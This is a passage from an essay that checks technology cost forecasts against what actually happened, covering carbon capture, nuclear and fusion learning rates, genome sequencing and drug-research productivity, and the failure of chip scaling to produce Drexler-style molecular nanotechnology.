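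These rates are weak evidence about the technology. They come from contract prices, which were available for only 37% of the data, and some firms sold their first tonnes below cost. Suppliers had also delivered only 1.2% of the contracted tonnes by the end of 2025, so they had hardly begun to learn from production. The deployment path is a bigger worry, because Meissner and colleagues found that Microsoft had bought 90% of the total, and the company has said it will stop signing contracts for now. Even so, in October 2026 the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy was still looking to solar for lessons in *How to Foster a Direct Air Capture Cost 'Miracle'* (2026).

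### Did nuclear reactors get more expensive with practice?

Reactor costs fell with experience in some countries. *Too cheap to meter?* cites learning rates of 2–15% for fission plants, depending on the country and the reactor design. It also cites Arnulf Grubler's 2010 finding of negative learning rates in France, meaning that costs rose as builders gained experience. But Abhishek Malhotra of IIT Delhi, who works with Schmidt, told Roberts that costs fell somewhat in France and South Korea, where central national programmes kept building without a break.

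Both could be right about France. The country built its reactors in series of nearly identical units. Later series were larger and more complicated, so costs could fall within a series but rise from one series to the next. The results also depend on how costs are measured. Economists often compare "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction and so make reactors that took many years to build look cheaper than they were.

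Advocates of nuclear power conclude that countries should pick one design and build it many times. Malhotra agrees that this has worked within individual countries, but he doubts that the learning carries over between them, because each country has its own safety rules and approval standards. A forecaster could put nuclear's learning rate anywhere from 15% to below zero, so choosing a rate for a new reactor amounts to forecasting politics and regulation.

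### Which technologies learn like solar?

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, proposed a way to choose a better comparison. They sort technologies by two properties:

- *Design complexity* depends on how many parts a product has and how tightly they interact. A phone works if its owner fits a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. The levels are simple, design-intensive and complex.
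- *Need for customisation* depends on how much the product has to change from place to place. A solar panel is the same in India and Switzerland, but a biomass plant depends on the local fuel. The levels are standardised, mass-customised and customised.

Together these make a grid of nine squares. Type 1 is the simple, standardised corner, which includes solar panels and LEDs. Type 2 covers the three squares next to it, and Type 3 covers the other five, which include today's nuclear plants. Simple products have high learning rates partly because manufacturers can improve the production process. A solar panel has few parts, but making one takes hundreds of steps, each of which can be improved. Complex plants are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), so engineers have to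 learn from full-size ones and may wait years for the next.

Schmidt thinks a forecaster can use the grid to tell whether to expect a learning rate of 10–12% or 20–25%, but not whether to expect 12% or 15%. Even that rough distinction is useful, because a tenfold fall in cost takes 18 to 22 doublings of cumulative production at the lower rates and 8 to 10 at the higher ones.

The grid fits solar and fission, but that is a weak test, because Malhotra and Schmidt built it from 12 technologies whose records they could already see. Carbon removal is a fairer test, and the grid does badly on it. Schmidt gave the worst square to power plants that burn biomass and bury the carbon dioxide, and thought air capture might be the one removal method that could reach Type 2. In Meissner and Burke's data, the biomass plants have a learning rate of about 8%, among the best of any method, and air capture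 has one of the worst. They explain that most of the biomass projects add equipment to existing plants. The ranking may well change, because so few tonnes have been delivered.

Electrolysers are harder to classify. The stack, where the water splits, looks suited to mass production, while the plant around it needs local engineering. That would justify some caution about applying solar's learning rate to the whole plant, but the classification grid could not have been used to predict a 50% rise in costs in one year, which came largely from inflation.

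### The rate for fusion plants

Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so fusion has no learning rate to measure. Lingxi Tang, Noll and Schmidt of ETH Zurich estimated a rate in *Nature Energy* in 2026. According to Live in the Future, they related unit size, design complexity and need for customisation to the learning rates of existing technologies, then asked experts where fusion falls on each, and one expert called its complexity "literally off the scale".

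Tang and colleagues concluded that a learning rate of 2–8% was reasonable for fusion, with tokamaks and laser fusion near the bottom of that range. Energy models and investors had usually assumed 8–20%. In IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Tang said this was the first range based on evidence. *Too cheap to meter?* gives the study's range as 8–20%, but that seems to be the assumption the study criticised. After ten doublings, a plant that first cost $10,000 per kilowatt would cost about $8,200 at 2%, $4,300 at 8% and $1,100 at 20%.

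This learning rate is still borrowed, though from technologies that resemble fusion more than solar panels do. Egemen Kolemen, a plasma physicist at Princeton, objected that analysts had also expected solar to stay expensive until China invested heavily in it. But China mainly changed the number of panels the world made. Building more fusion plants would make them cheaper at any positive learning rate, but at 2% even a huge building programme would not help much. Kolemen's better point is that nobody has built a fusion power plant yet. A simpler or smaller machine than the tokamak could have a different learning rate.

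### The three tests

Fusion has no outcome to judge, and most of the hydrogen and air-capture forecasts still have years to run.

| Forecast | Did cost fall at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie: electrolysers 35–50% cheaper by 2025 | No: costs rose more than 50% in a year | Almost certainly not | No: green hydrogen still costs more than grey |
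| BloombergNEF: green hydrogen 75% cheaper by 2030 | No, so far | Not due, but BloombergNEF now expects a smaller fall by 2050 | Not yet |
| Air capture at $100 per tonne, if it learns like solar | No, so far: contract prices are flat or rising | No date | Not yet |

The revised forecasts could be too gloomy. BloombergNEF tripled an estimate for 2050 soon after a bad year for electrolyser prices, and Meissner and Burke note that solar's costs also rose between about 2001 and 2005, when silicon was scarce. Most of the fall in solar's costs came after that.

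## Did cheaper genome sequencing bring the medicine that was forecast?

Cheaper genome sequencing brought some of the medicine that forecasters predicted, mostly later than they expected and mostly for rare diseases, pregnancy and some cancers. Unlike hydrogen or carbon capture, sequencing improved faster than the technology people compared it with. A human genome is the roughly three billion chemical letters, or "bases", of a person's DNA. The cost of reading one fell about 170,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, compared with the roughly 1,300-fold fall that Moore's law would have implied.

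### Carlson's curves

In the summer of 2000 the biophysicist Rob Carlson began collecting figures on how quickly people could read DNA (sequencing) and make it to order (synthesis). Hardly anyone had published such figures, so he telephoned laboratories and searched technical notes, as Carlson (2022) recalls. In a 2003 paper he charted the number of bases one person could read or write in a day alongside the number of transistors on a chip. A reviewer of the paper was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially", and the physicist Freeman Dyson also doubted the trend. Kurzweil later cited the charts, and a 2006 article in The Economist popularized the name "Carlson curves".

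Carlson (2005), in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, pointed out that the doubling time of chips depended on investment plans for factories costing billions of dollars. Biology was cheap, so he expected it to change much faster than chips rather than follow a Moore's law of its own. He guessed that his curves were a lower bound on future productivity.

He was right about reading DNA but wrong about writing it. By his figures, the number of bases one person could read in a day rose from 576,000 in 1999 to 54 billion in 2012. It doubled every nine and a half months over that period, compared with every 2.9 years from 1986 to 1999. The number of bases one person could write in a day doubled about once a year in the 1990s, but only every 20 months between 2000 and 2007. Companies then stopped selling new synthesis machines for about a decade, so the series ends in 2007.

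### The cost of reading a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since 2001, and plots Moore's law on the same charts for comparison. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, lists the whole series.

| Period | Cost per genome | Actual fall | Fall at Moore's law pace | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
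| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 8-fold | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 4-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | $7,743 to $1,245 | 6-fold | 4-fold | 1.5 years |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 to $562 | 2-fold | 10-fold | 5.7 years |

Some copies of the series end at $525 instead of $562, including the one in HolonIQ's *Average cost of sequencing a human genome, 2001-2022 (USD Millions)* (2023).

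The sudden fall in 2008 came from a change of method. Until late 2007 the centres used a refined version of the method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. Their machines read 500–600 bases from each DNA fragment, but only about a hundred fragments at a time. From January 2008 the centres' figures are for massively parallel sequencing. In the version that came to dominate, made by Illumina, a machine fixes millions of short fragments to a glass surface and copies each one many times. It then adds one fluorescent base at a time to every fragment and photographs the surface after each step. The colours in successive photographs give the bases of all the fragments at once.

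Each fragment yields only 75–150 bases, so the laboratory has to read every part of the genome more times to piece it together reliably. NHGRI allows for this in its estimate:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × number of times each base is read

In October 2007, sequencing a human genome cost about $7.1 million ($397 per million bases × 3,000 million bases × 6 reads of each base). By April 2008 it cost $1.35 million ($15 × 3,000 × 30). The cost of reading a base had fallen 26-fold in six months, but the cost of a usable genome had fallen only about fivefold, because each base now had to be read 30 times instead of 6.

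Forecasts that extended sequencing's own cost trend would have been badly wrong both before and after the switch. At the 2001–2007 rate of decline, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost. A forecaster who extended the 2007–2011 rate would have expected a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent in 2022.

The fall in sequencing prices had slowed by 2012. Carlson wrote on his blog, synthesis (2014), that prices had "stopped falling precipitously". He blamed a lack of competition, because Illumina supplied so many of the machines that it effectively set prices for the whole industry. Competitors have since appeared. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* puts the price of a genome at €100–200, and Carlson's update on synthesis (2025) describes the Ultima UG100, a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human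 genomes a year.

Computer chips explain little of this progress. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly asked Carlson whether sequencing would keep getting cheaper if Moore's law stopped. Carlson replied that most of the fall in cost came from running more reactions in parallel, new methods and cheaper chemicals. He made an exception for turning the raw data into something people can understand, which he thought cost at least as much as reading the DNA. NHGRI's figures leave out most of that work, including finding and interpreting a patient's mutations, so a hospital pays more for a diagnosis than the figures suggest.

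### Writing DNA stayed expensive

Biologists make a gene by joining short strands of synthetic DNA. In Carlson's figures, the prices of both the strands and the genes fell much more slowly than the cost of sequencing DNA.

| Year | Reading a human genome | Making a gene, per base | Making short strands, per base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $53.8 million | $4.00 | $0.15 |
| 2006 | $11.7 million | $1.00 | $0.10 |
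| 2010 | $31,500 | $0.35 | $0.07 |
| 2014 | $4,920 | $0.15 | $0.06 |
| 2017 | $1,508 | $0.02 | $0.05 |
| Fall, 2003–2017 | 36,000-fold | 200-fold | 3-fold |

Moore's law would have meant a 128-fold fall over those 14 years, so gene prices did keep pace with chips until 2017. The University of Cincinnati's *What computers tell us about synthetic biology* (2022) likewise reports that gene prices had roughly halved every two years since 2010. But prices now seem to have stopped falling. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company Elegen cut its price for long, accurate genes to $0.07 per base pair, matching the price of lower-quality DNA. A base pair contains two bases, so Elegen charges about $0.035 per base, more than Carlson's figure for 2017.

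Gene synthesis companies had promised much more. According to an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN, Gen9's technology made the "relentless pace" of Moore's law "now achievable in gene synthesis". In 2013 Gen9 was selling genes for about $0.07 per base, and its chief executive expected production costs to fall by orders of magnitude. The head of Cambrian Genomics suggested that costs would immediately fall 100,000-fold. A year later Carlson was still waiting for either company to ship DNA at the prices it had suggested.

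Carlson's post *On DNA and Transistors* attributes the difference between gene synthesis and chipmaking to demand. Chipmakers could afford falling prices because customers wanted more transistors in every new device. A drug company that makes a protein in living cells needs only one correct copy of the gene, because the cells copy it as they multiply. The world market for synthetic genes was just $137 million in 2014, and some suppliers sold below cost. Carlson concluded that Moore's law "doesn't tell you anything about any other technology".

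### What forecasters promised patients

Forecasts of genomic medicine began before sequencing was cheap. In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Bill Clinton said, without giving a date, that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

In 2001, Francis Collins, who led the American part of the Human Genome Project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick published forecasts in the medical journal JAMA. They expected predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010. By 2020, they expected gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and cancer treatment matched to the genetic fingerprint of each tumour.

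According to Physics Today, Illumina scientist Wakelin predicted in October 2010 that a genome would cost $1,000 within a couple of years. The magazine also mentioned genomes becoming part of routine medical care. Illumina claimed to have reached $1,000 in 2014, but NHGRI's average cost per genome did not fall below that until November 2019.

Kurzweil went further, arguing by the late 2000s that medicine had become an information technology because scientists could read genes and would soon be able to reprogram them. He concluded that it would improve exponentially under his law of accelerating returns. In 2009 he told readers of the British newspaper The Sun that in around 20 years people would be able to halt and then reverse ageing.

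All these forecasts rest on an inference from progress in reading genes to progress in medicine. People kept making them after the first deadlines had passed. The American technology think tank ITIF (2018) compared the falling cost of sequencing a genome with Moore's law to illustrate how rapidly biomedicine had advanced. HolonIQ suggested that gene therapies, which then cost millions of dollars, might follow a similar path. But the therapies' list prices have mostly risen. The first gene therapy for an inherited disease in the United States cost $850,000 in 2017, and a treatment for a rare brain disease cost $4.25 million in 2024.

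### What had arrived by 2026

Sequencing changed diagnosis much more than treatment. The clearest success is the prenatal blood test for Down's syndrome, which went on sale in 2011. A pregnant woman's blood contains loose fragments of DNA, typically about a tenth of them from the placenta. If the fetus has an extra copy of chromosome 21, fragments of that chromosome are about 5% more common than usual. Detecting such a small difference requires counting a very large number of fragments, which was impractical before massively parallel sequencing. Millions of women now take the test each year.

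Doctors also use sequencing to diagnose rare diseases, most of which have a genetic cause. In a British pilot study published in 2021, whole-genome sequencing led to a diagnosis for about a quarter of the patients. Many of them had spent years seeing specialists without getting one. However, a diagnosis often doesn't lead to a treatment.

Collins and McKusick came closest to being right about cancer. American regulators approved the first broad genetic tests for tumours in 2017, and several drugs work only against tumours with particular mutations. But Alyson Haslam and colleagues estimated that in 2020 only about 14% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and that about 7% would respond.

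Common diseases have been much harder. The predictive tests arrived on time, and companies were selling them to the public by 2007. Most customers learned little from them, because the risk of diabetes or heart disease usually depends on many genetic differences with tiny effects, as well as on how people live. Collins himself wrote in 2010 that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest. Genetics did lead to a new class of cholesterol drugs in 2015, after researchers found families with unusual versions of a gene called PCSK9. But the most important new drugs for diabetes and obesity, such as semaglutide, came from research on gut hormones that began long before sequencing was cheap.

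Sickle-cell disease shows how little the cost of reading DNA can matter. In the 1950s, biochemists identified the change in haemoglobin that causes it, but regulators didn't approve the first gene-editing treatment for it until late 2023. Researchers first needed a safe way to change the DNA of patients' blood-forming cells.

Where researchers already had the other tools, cheap sequencing helped quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. People were getting it by that December. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers designed for his particular mutation in about six months. His treatment is close to what forecasters had in mind in 2000, though so far very few patients have had a similar one.

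### New drugs per research dollar fell a hundredfold

While sequencing and other research tools were getting cheaper, drug research was getting more expensive. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars companies spent on research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

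Drug approvals per dollar of research spending halved every nine years for 60 years, a hundredfold fall. The number of approvals hardly changed, at 20–30 a year, so nearly all of the fall came from rising spending. Over the same period, companies adopted DNA sequencing, automated testing of chemicals, and computer-aided drug design, and these methods improved about as much as computer chips did.

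The 2012 paper proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to compete with an ever-larger stock of old ones that work well and are now cheap.
- Regulators have become more cautious after each safety failure.
- Companies tended to respond to competition by adding staff and money.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass testing would improve a drug's chance of working in people.

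In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell later put most weight on the cheap old drugs and on the quality of the models, such as animals and cells in a dish, that researchers use to decide which drugs to test in patients. A model's "predictive validity" is how closely its ranking of possible drugs matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. Scannell argues that predictive validity generally matters more than being able to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates.

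Companies also have less use for a good disease model once it has helped them find good drugs. Tests on animals with bacterial infections predicted well which antibiotics would cure people, so companies found good antibiotics. The patents then expired, the drugs became cheap, and companies had little reason to look for more. That left researchers with diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor. In the same essay, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity, because it had made the least progress on the steps that limit drug research.

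Carlson similarly estimated in 2013 that research accounts for only 1–10% of a final product's cost, and that most of the rest goes on turning the research into something customers will buy. If development costs $50 million, cutting the bill for synthetic DNA from $50,000 to $500 saves about 0.1%, and free DNA would save hardly any more.

Eroom's law is a crude measure because it gives a Covid vaccine that protects billions of people the same weight as a drug that slightly improves on an old one, and because standards for approval have changed since the 1950s. But Scannell found a similar decline in several financial measures of the industry's research, which don't depend on counting drugs.

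The fall in drug research productivity ended around 2010, and the number of approvals a year has roughly doubled since. Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall. Even with level spending, doubling approvals would have reversed only one of nearly seven halvings in productivity. Genetics probably contributed to the improvement, because it lets researchers match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it and build better models of that disease. This works best for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients on average. By this account, genomics did raise the output of drug research, but after two decades and mainly for small groups of patients.

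### The three tests

| Forecast | Did the quantity grow at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakelin, 2010: a $1,000 genome in a couple of years | No rate given, but sequencing had far outpaced Moore's law | No: between 2014 and 2019 | Partly: routine in pregnancy and for some rare diseases and cancers |
| Gen9: gene synthesis at the pace of Moore's law | Yes until about 2017, apparently no since | No date | None stated |
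| Collins and McKusick, 2001: common-disease tests by 2010, designer drugs and matched cancer treatment by 2020 | No rate given | Tests yes, drugs mostly no | Partly: a minority of cancer patients benefit, and the tests help few people |
| Kurzweil, 2009: medicine improves like computing, and people can reverse ageing in around 20 years | No: new drugs per research dollar fell until about 2010 and have recovered only modestly | Not due until about 2029 | Not yet |

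Sequencing became cheaper faster than a forecast based on chips would have predicted, but the promised treatments mostly came late or not at all. Collins and McKusick's deadline for the drugs passed in about 2025, even after adding the usual margin of a quarter of the forecast period. Some of the drugs may still arrive, because companies often need more than ten years to turn a discovery into an approved drug.

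## Did shrinking chips lead to molecular nanotechnology?

Manufacturers kept shrinking chips for decades, but nobody has built the machines that some forecasters expected to follow, which would make products by putting each molecule in a chosen place. People have become much better at building with molecules, mostly through chemistry and biology, which the chip curve didn't measure. Forecasts about genomes at least extended the curve of a tool that doctors could use, while these forecasts used the curve of one way of making things to predict when a very different one would arrive.

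### What Drexler proposed

The idea came from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond, one after another. An assembler could build a huge range of products, including more assemblers. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, one of the main advocates, used a potato to explain the economics in MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997). A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins, yet costs less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes.

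Merkle described a robotic arm about 100 nanometres long, built from a few million atoms and working in a vacuum. (A nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre, and a red blood cell is about 8,000 nm across.) He expected such arms to make materials more than 50 times stronger than steel of the same weight, and surgical tools that could work on single cells. *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, calculates that the vision of another advocate, J. Storrs Hall, would correspond to an American economy about 160 times its present size.

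The word "nanotechnology" soon covered much more than Drexler's version. In *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle noted that people applied it to stain-resistant trousers, sun-tan lotion and the printing of chips. Government programmes usually define it by size, roughly 1 to 100 nm, so chips met the definition in the early 2000s. Drexler's version is defined by how products are made rather than by the size of their parts, and its advocates now call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing.

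### From atoms per bit to a date

In 1988 the IBM physicist Robert Keyes plotted the number of atoms that computers used to store one bit, a single 0 or 1. The number had fallen exponentially for decades, and if the trend continued, it would reach one atom sometime between 2010 and 2020.

Keyes was studying the limits of electronics and did not forecast assemblers. Keyes (1992), in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, also reported that the smallest features on a chip had halved in width every five years. That trend reaches the atomic scale much later than the trend in atoms per bit. Bell Labs' *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) extended the feature-width trend to 100 nm in about 2000. At the same rate, features would shrink to 0.25 nm, roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon, in about 2043. The number of atoms per bit probably fell faster because it also drops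 when engineers make a device thinner or switch to another kind of device. A forecaster could therefore put the atomic scale in the 2010s by extending atoms per bit, or in the 2040s by extending feature width.

Advocates of nanotechnology used the earlier dates. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a 1991 book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, quotes IBM's Patrick Arnett, who expected transistors to be "at the atomic scale at 2020 or so" if the shrinking trend continued.

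Merkle was more careful than most. He wrote in 1997 that the scientifically correct answer to when molecular manufacturing would arrive was "I don't know". He then extrapolated 50 years of progress in computing and concluded that keeping that progress on schedule "will require the development of molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020". He called this forecasting method philosophically debatable and said the date depended on how hard people tried. At a 1999 congressional hearing, he compared the task to developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets, according to the American Institute of Physics.

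Merkle's forecast is that computing can stay on its curve only if somebody develops molecular manufacturing. The need for an invention is weak evidence that it will arrive. Stine reasoned the same way in 1961, when he concluded from his speed curve that a breakthrough in propulsion had to be on the way.

In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Kurzweil said that electronic and mechanical technologies were both shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, parts shrink about 31-fold in twenty years. To be under 100 nm by 2023, a part would have had to be smaller than about 3 micrometres in 2003, far thinner than a human hair. Chips had such parts, but cars, kettles and most other machines did not, so Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't follow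 even from his own rate.

Two years later, Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s. He expected inexpensive table-top devices to make almost anything on demand from cheap raw materials, and robots the size of blood cells, called "nanobots", to travel through the bloodstream destroying germs, correcting errors in DNA and reversing ageing. Futurism's *Kurzweil* reports that he has since predicted nanobots in human bodies by the 2030s. *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?*, DT Next's review of his 2024 sequel, reports that he still considers them only a few years away.

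The investor Steve Jurvetson made a narrower forecast in 2004. He wrote in *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics* that silicon transistors would be as obsolete as vacuum tubes within 25 years, and he expected circuits made from molecules to continue Moore's law.

### Printing smaller lines is not assembling molecules

Manufacturers make chips by lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals remove part of the coating, and further steps add or etch away material through the gaps. Each step moves enormous numbers of atoms without controlling where any particular atom goes. Learning to draw narrower lines taught manufacturers very little about how to pick up a molecule and bond it to another.

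Drexler and his co-authors themselves wrote in 1991, in the same chapter that quotes Arnett, that "it seems that microtechnology cannot be refined into nanotechnology". Chip engineers start with large pieces of material and try to make smaller features. Chemists can already make small molecules and need to build bigger things from them without losing control of the structure.

A useful forecast would have needed a trend in something that assemblers depend on, such as how fast and how reliably a machine can place molecules. Merkle wrote in 1997 that an assembler that copies itself in a day, using a few hundred million operations, must finish each one in a fraction of a millisecond and make fewer than one error in a billion. The best tool available, the scanning probe microscope, moves atoms with a very sharp tip and took hours to arrange a few of them. A good chemical reaction goes wrong about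 once in a hundred times.

At an hour per atom, the microscope was about 12 million times too slow. Even if its speed had doubled every two years from 1997, it would not have been fast enough until about 2044, and nobody had any data to suggest that it would improve at that rate.

### What chips did

Extending the chip trend itself worked well for a long time. The most advanced chips of 1990 had features about 800 nm wide. At Keyes's rate of one halving every five years, features would have shrunk to 12.5 nm by 2020, and the finest wires on that year's leading chips were about 15 nm wide.

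Other dimensions fell behind the forecasts. The industry's 2001 roadmap, reproduced by the National Academies, expected that by 2016 memory chips would reach 22 nm and the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current, would shrink from 65 to 9 nm. Memory makers were roughly on time. But Theis (2007), an IBM researcher, gave the gate length in production as 35 nm, when the roadmap had forecast 25 nm. Theis's slides also showed a laboratory transistor with a 6 nm gate, which IBM had reported in 2002. Gates on the leading chips of 2026 are still about 14 nm long, more than twice that length.

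The names of chip generations suggest much smaller parts. According to the physicist Richard Jones in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, the name once tracked the gate length, but it is now best regarded as a marketing device. He recommends measuring the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which is the distance between neighbouring gates multiplied by the distance between neighbouring wires. The industry's roadmap, which the engineering society IEEE now publishes, gives these typical dimensions:

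| Name | Year | Distance between gates | Distance between wires | Smallest transistor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 nm" | 2020 | 51 nm | 30 nm | 1,530 nm² |
| "3 nm" | 2022 | 48 nm | 24 nm | 1,152 nm² |
| "2 nm" | 2025 | 45 nm | 20 nm | 900 nm² |

If names like "2 nm" were real lengths, the area of a transistor would have fallen by 84% between the first and last rows. It fell by 41%, so the number of transistors in a given area was doubling about every six and a half years. Jones finds a doubling every 2.2 years up to 2002. The top layer of silicon in the area of a "2 nm" transistor still has room for about 6,000 atoms.

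Merkle had expected chipmakers to need something better than lithography within a decade or so, but they improved lithography instead. Since about 2020 the leading factories have printed their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, using machines that cost more than $100 million each. Chipmakers had far more money than any nanotechnology programme and a strong reason to spend it on whatever would keep chips shrinking, but they didn't choose molecular assembly.

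Chipmakers also began to build upwards. In the "2 nm" generation, the gate wraps completely around several thin, stacked strips of silicon. According to Jones, the roadmap projects that manufacturers will stack two transistors by about 2031, then stop shrinking them and add more layers of circuits. Flash memory makers had already made this change. By the early 2010s their smallest cells held only around a hundred electrons, so losing a few could corrupt the data. From 2013 they switched to larger cells in layers, and the densest chips now have more than 300 layers. The number of electrons in each cell rose, although forecasters had expected it to keep falling towards one.

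Silicon's rivals had a more basic problem, which Keyes had described in 1992. A transistor is either on or off over most of its range of input voltages, so it works even if it is slightly faulty or the signal is noisy. Several alternatives worked in the laboratory but needed exact adjustment, and Keyes did not think manufacturers could adjust millions of them. Jurvetson's molecular circuits have not yet replaced silicon in any mainstream computer.

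### One atom per bit, but only in the laboratory

Researchers did reach one atom per bit by the time Keyes's trend line predicted. In 2002 a team at the University of Wisconsin stored each bit as the presence or absence of one silicon atom. According to Physics World, each bit needed a patch of 5 × 4 atoms, because the other 19 kept neighbouring bits apart. In 2012 IBM made a magnetic bit from 12 iron atoms, and in 2017 it stored a bit in a single holmium atom. Both IBM bits worked only near absolute zero.

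Commercial products were far from this. Hard disks in 2012 used about a million atoms per bit, according to Popular Science's *World's Smallest Memory Bit Stores Data Using Just 12 Atoms*. Reaching one atom per bit would have taken 20 halvings, and disks have become only a few times denser since then.

Speed was the main obstacle. In 2016 a team at Delft in the Netherlands made a one-kilobyte memory by pushing chlorine atoms across copper with the tip of a microscope. Its leader, Sander Otte, compared the process to a sliding puzzle, according to Kavli Foundation's *Smallest Hard Disk To Date Writes Information Atom By Atom*. Physics Today's *News publications place a kilobyte rewritable atomic memory within physics history* puts its density at 500 times that of the hard disks of the time, but notes that reading and writing were too slow for practical storage. The team needed minutes to write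 eight characters. Even at one minute per eight characters, filling a one-terabyte drive would take about 240,000 years.

### What people could build from molecules by 2026

Probe microscopes are still the only tools that can put chosen atoms in chosen places on a surface, and physicists use them mainly for research. NIST, the American standards laboratory, has used one to place single atoms in silicon for transistors the size of an atom. In 2003 a team in Osaka removed one silicon atom from a surface and put another back using only the mechanical force of the tip. An assembler would have to repeat this basic operation hundreds of millions of times a day.

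Chemists and biologists build much larger structures by letting molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a researcher mixes one long strand of DNA with about 200 short ones. Each short strand sticks to two or more chosen places on the long one and pulls them together, so the long strand folds into a planned shape about 100 nm across. One drop of liquid can produce billions of copies. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) shows a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. By 2017 a group in Munich had joined many DNA origami pieces into objects of roughly 100 million atoms.

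Some of these structures move. In 2018 another Munich group made a DNA arm 25 nm long that electric fields could swing in milliseconds, although it could not build anything with atomic precision. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a small molecule that travels along a track, picking up amino acids and joining them in order. The molecule took about 12 hours to add each one. A ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, adds one in tens of milliseconds, around a million times faster.

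Protein design has produced the most useful results. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. Researchers use computers to choose the sequence of amino acids, and living cells make the protein. South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a designed protein particle in 2022, and researchers have since designed working enzymes. Every atom in such a protein has a planned place, which is much of what Drexler wanted. But the method depends on ribosomes and water, and it produces soft materials, not diamond or steel.

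### Drexler and Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two in the magazine of the American Chemical Society.

Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. He said they would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours.

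Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that he meant factories with conveyors and computer control, not artificial life. He said that bringing the right molecules together in the right position would make them react correctly and prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley believed this would work for only a "very, very short list" of reactions, because most need a surrounding group of atoms to guide them, as an enzyme does.

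Drexler was right that his proposal did not include Smalley's fingers, but the argument did depend, as Smalley said, on how many reactions people could control by position alone, and nobody knew. The Osaka experiment showed that at least one reaction could be controlled this way, but researchers have demonstrated few others since. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions that systems using this method might achieve.

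Without those figures nobody could estimate a date, however steadily chips shrank. Even so, Kurzweil told Congress in April 2003 that the consensus was that molecular assembly was feasible. At the same hearing Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote the technology, said the controversy continued and asked for an independent review. In her testimony, published as *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), she cited estimates that a large, focused project could succeed in 10 to 15 years, but nobody funded such a project.

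### Why the field took another path

Drexler later gave that lack of a project as the main reason. In his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, he argued that the US government's nanotechnology programme won support by promising to build things atom by atom, then spent its money on nanoscale materials and devices. The leaders of the new field distanced themselves from his ideas, partly because of public fears about self-copying machines. Chemists and molecular biologists made progress in atomically precise construction but did not call it nanotechnology or organise it as an engineering project.

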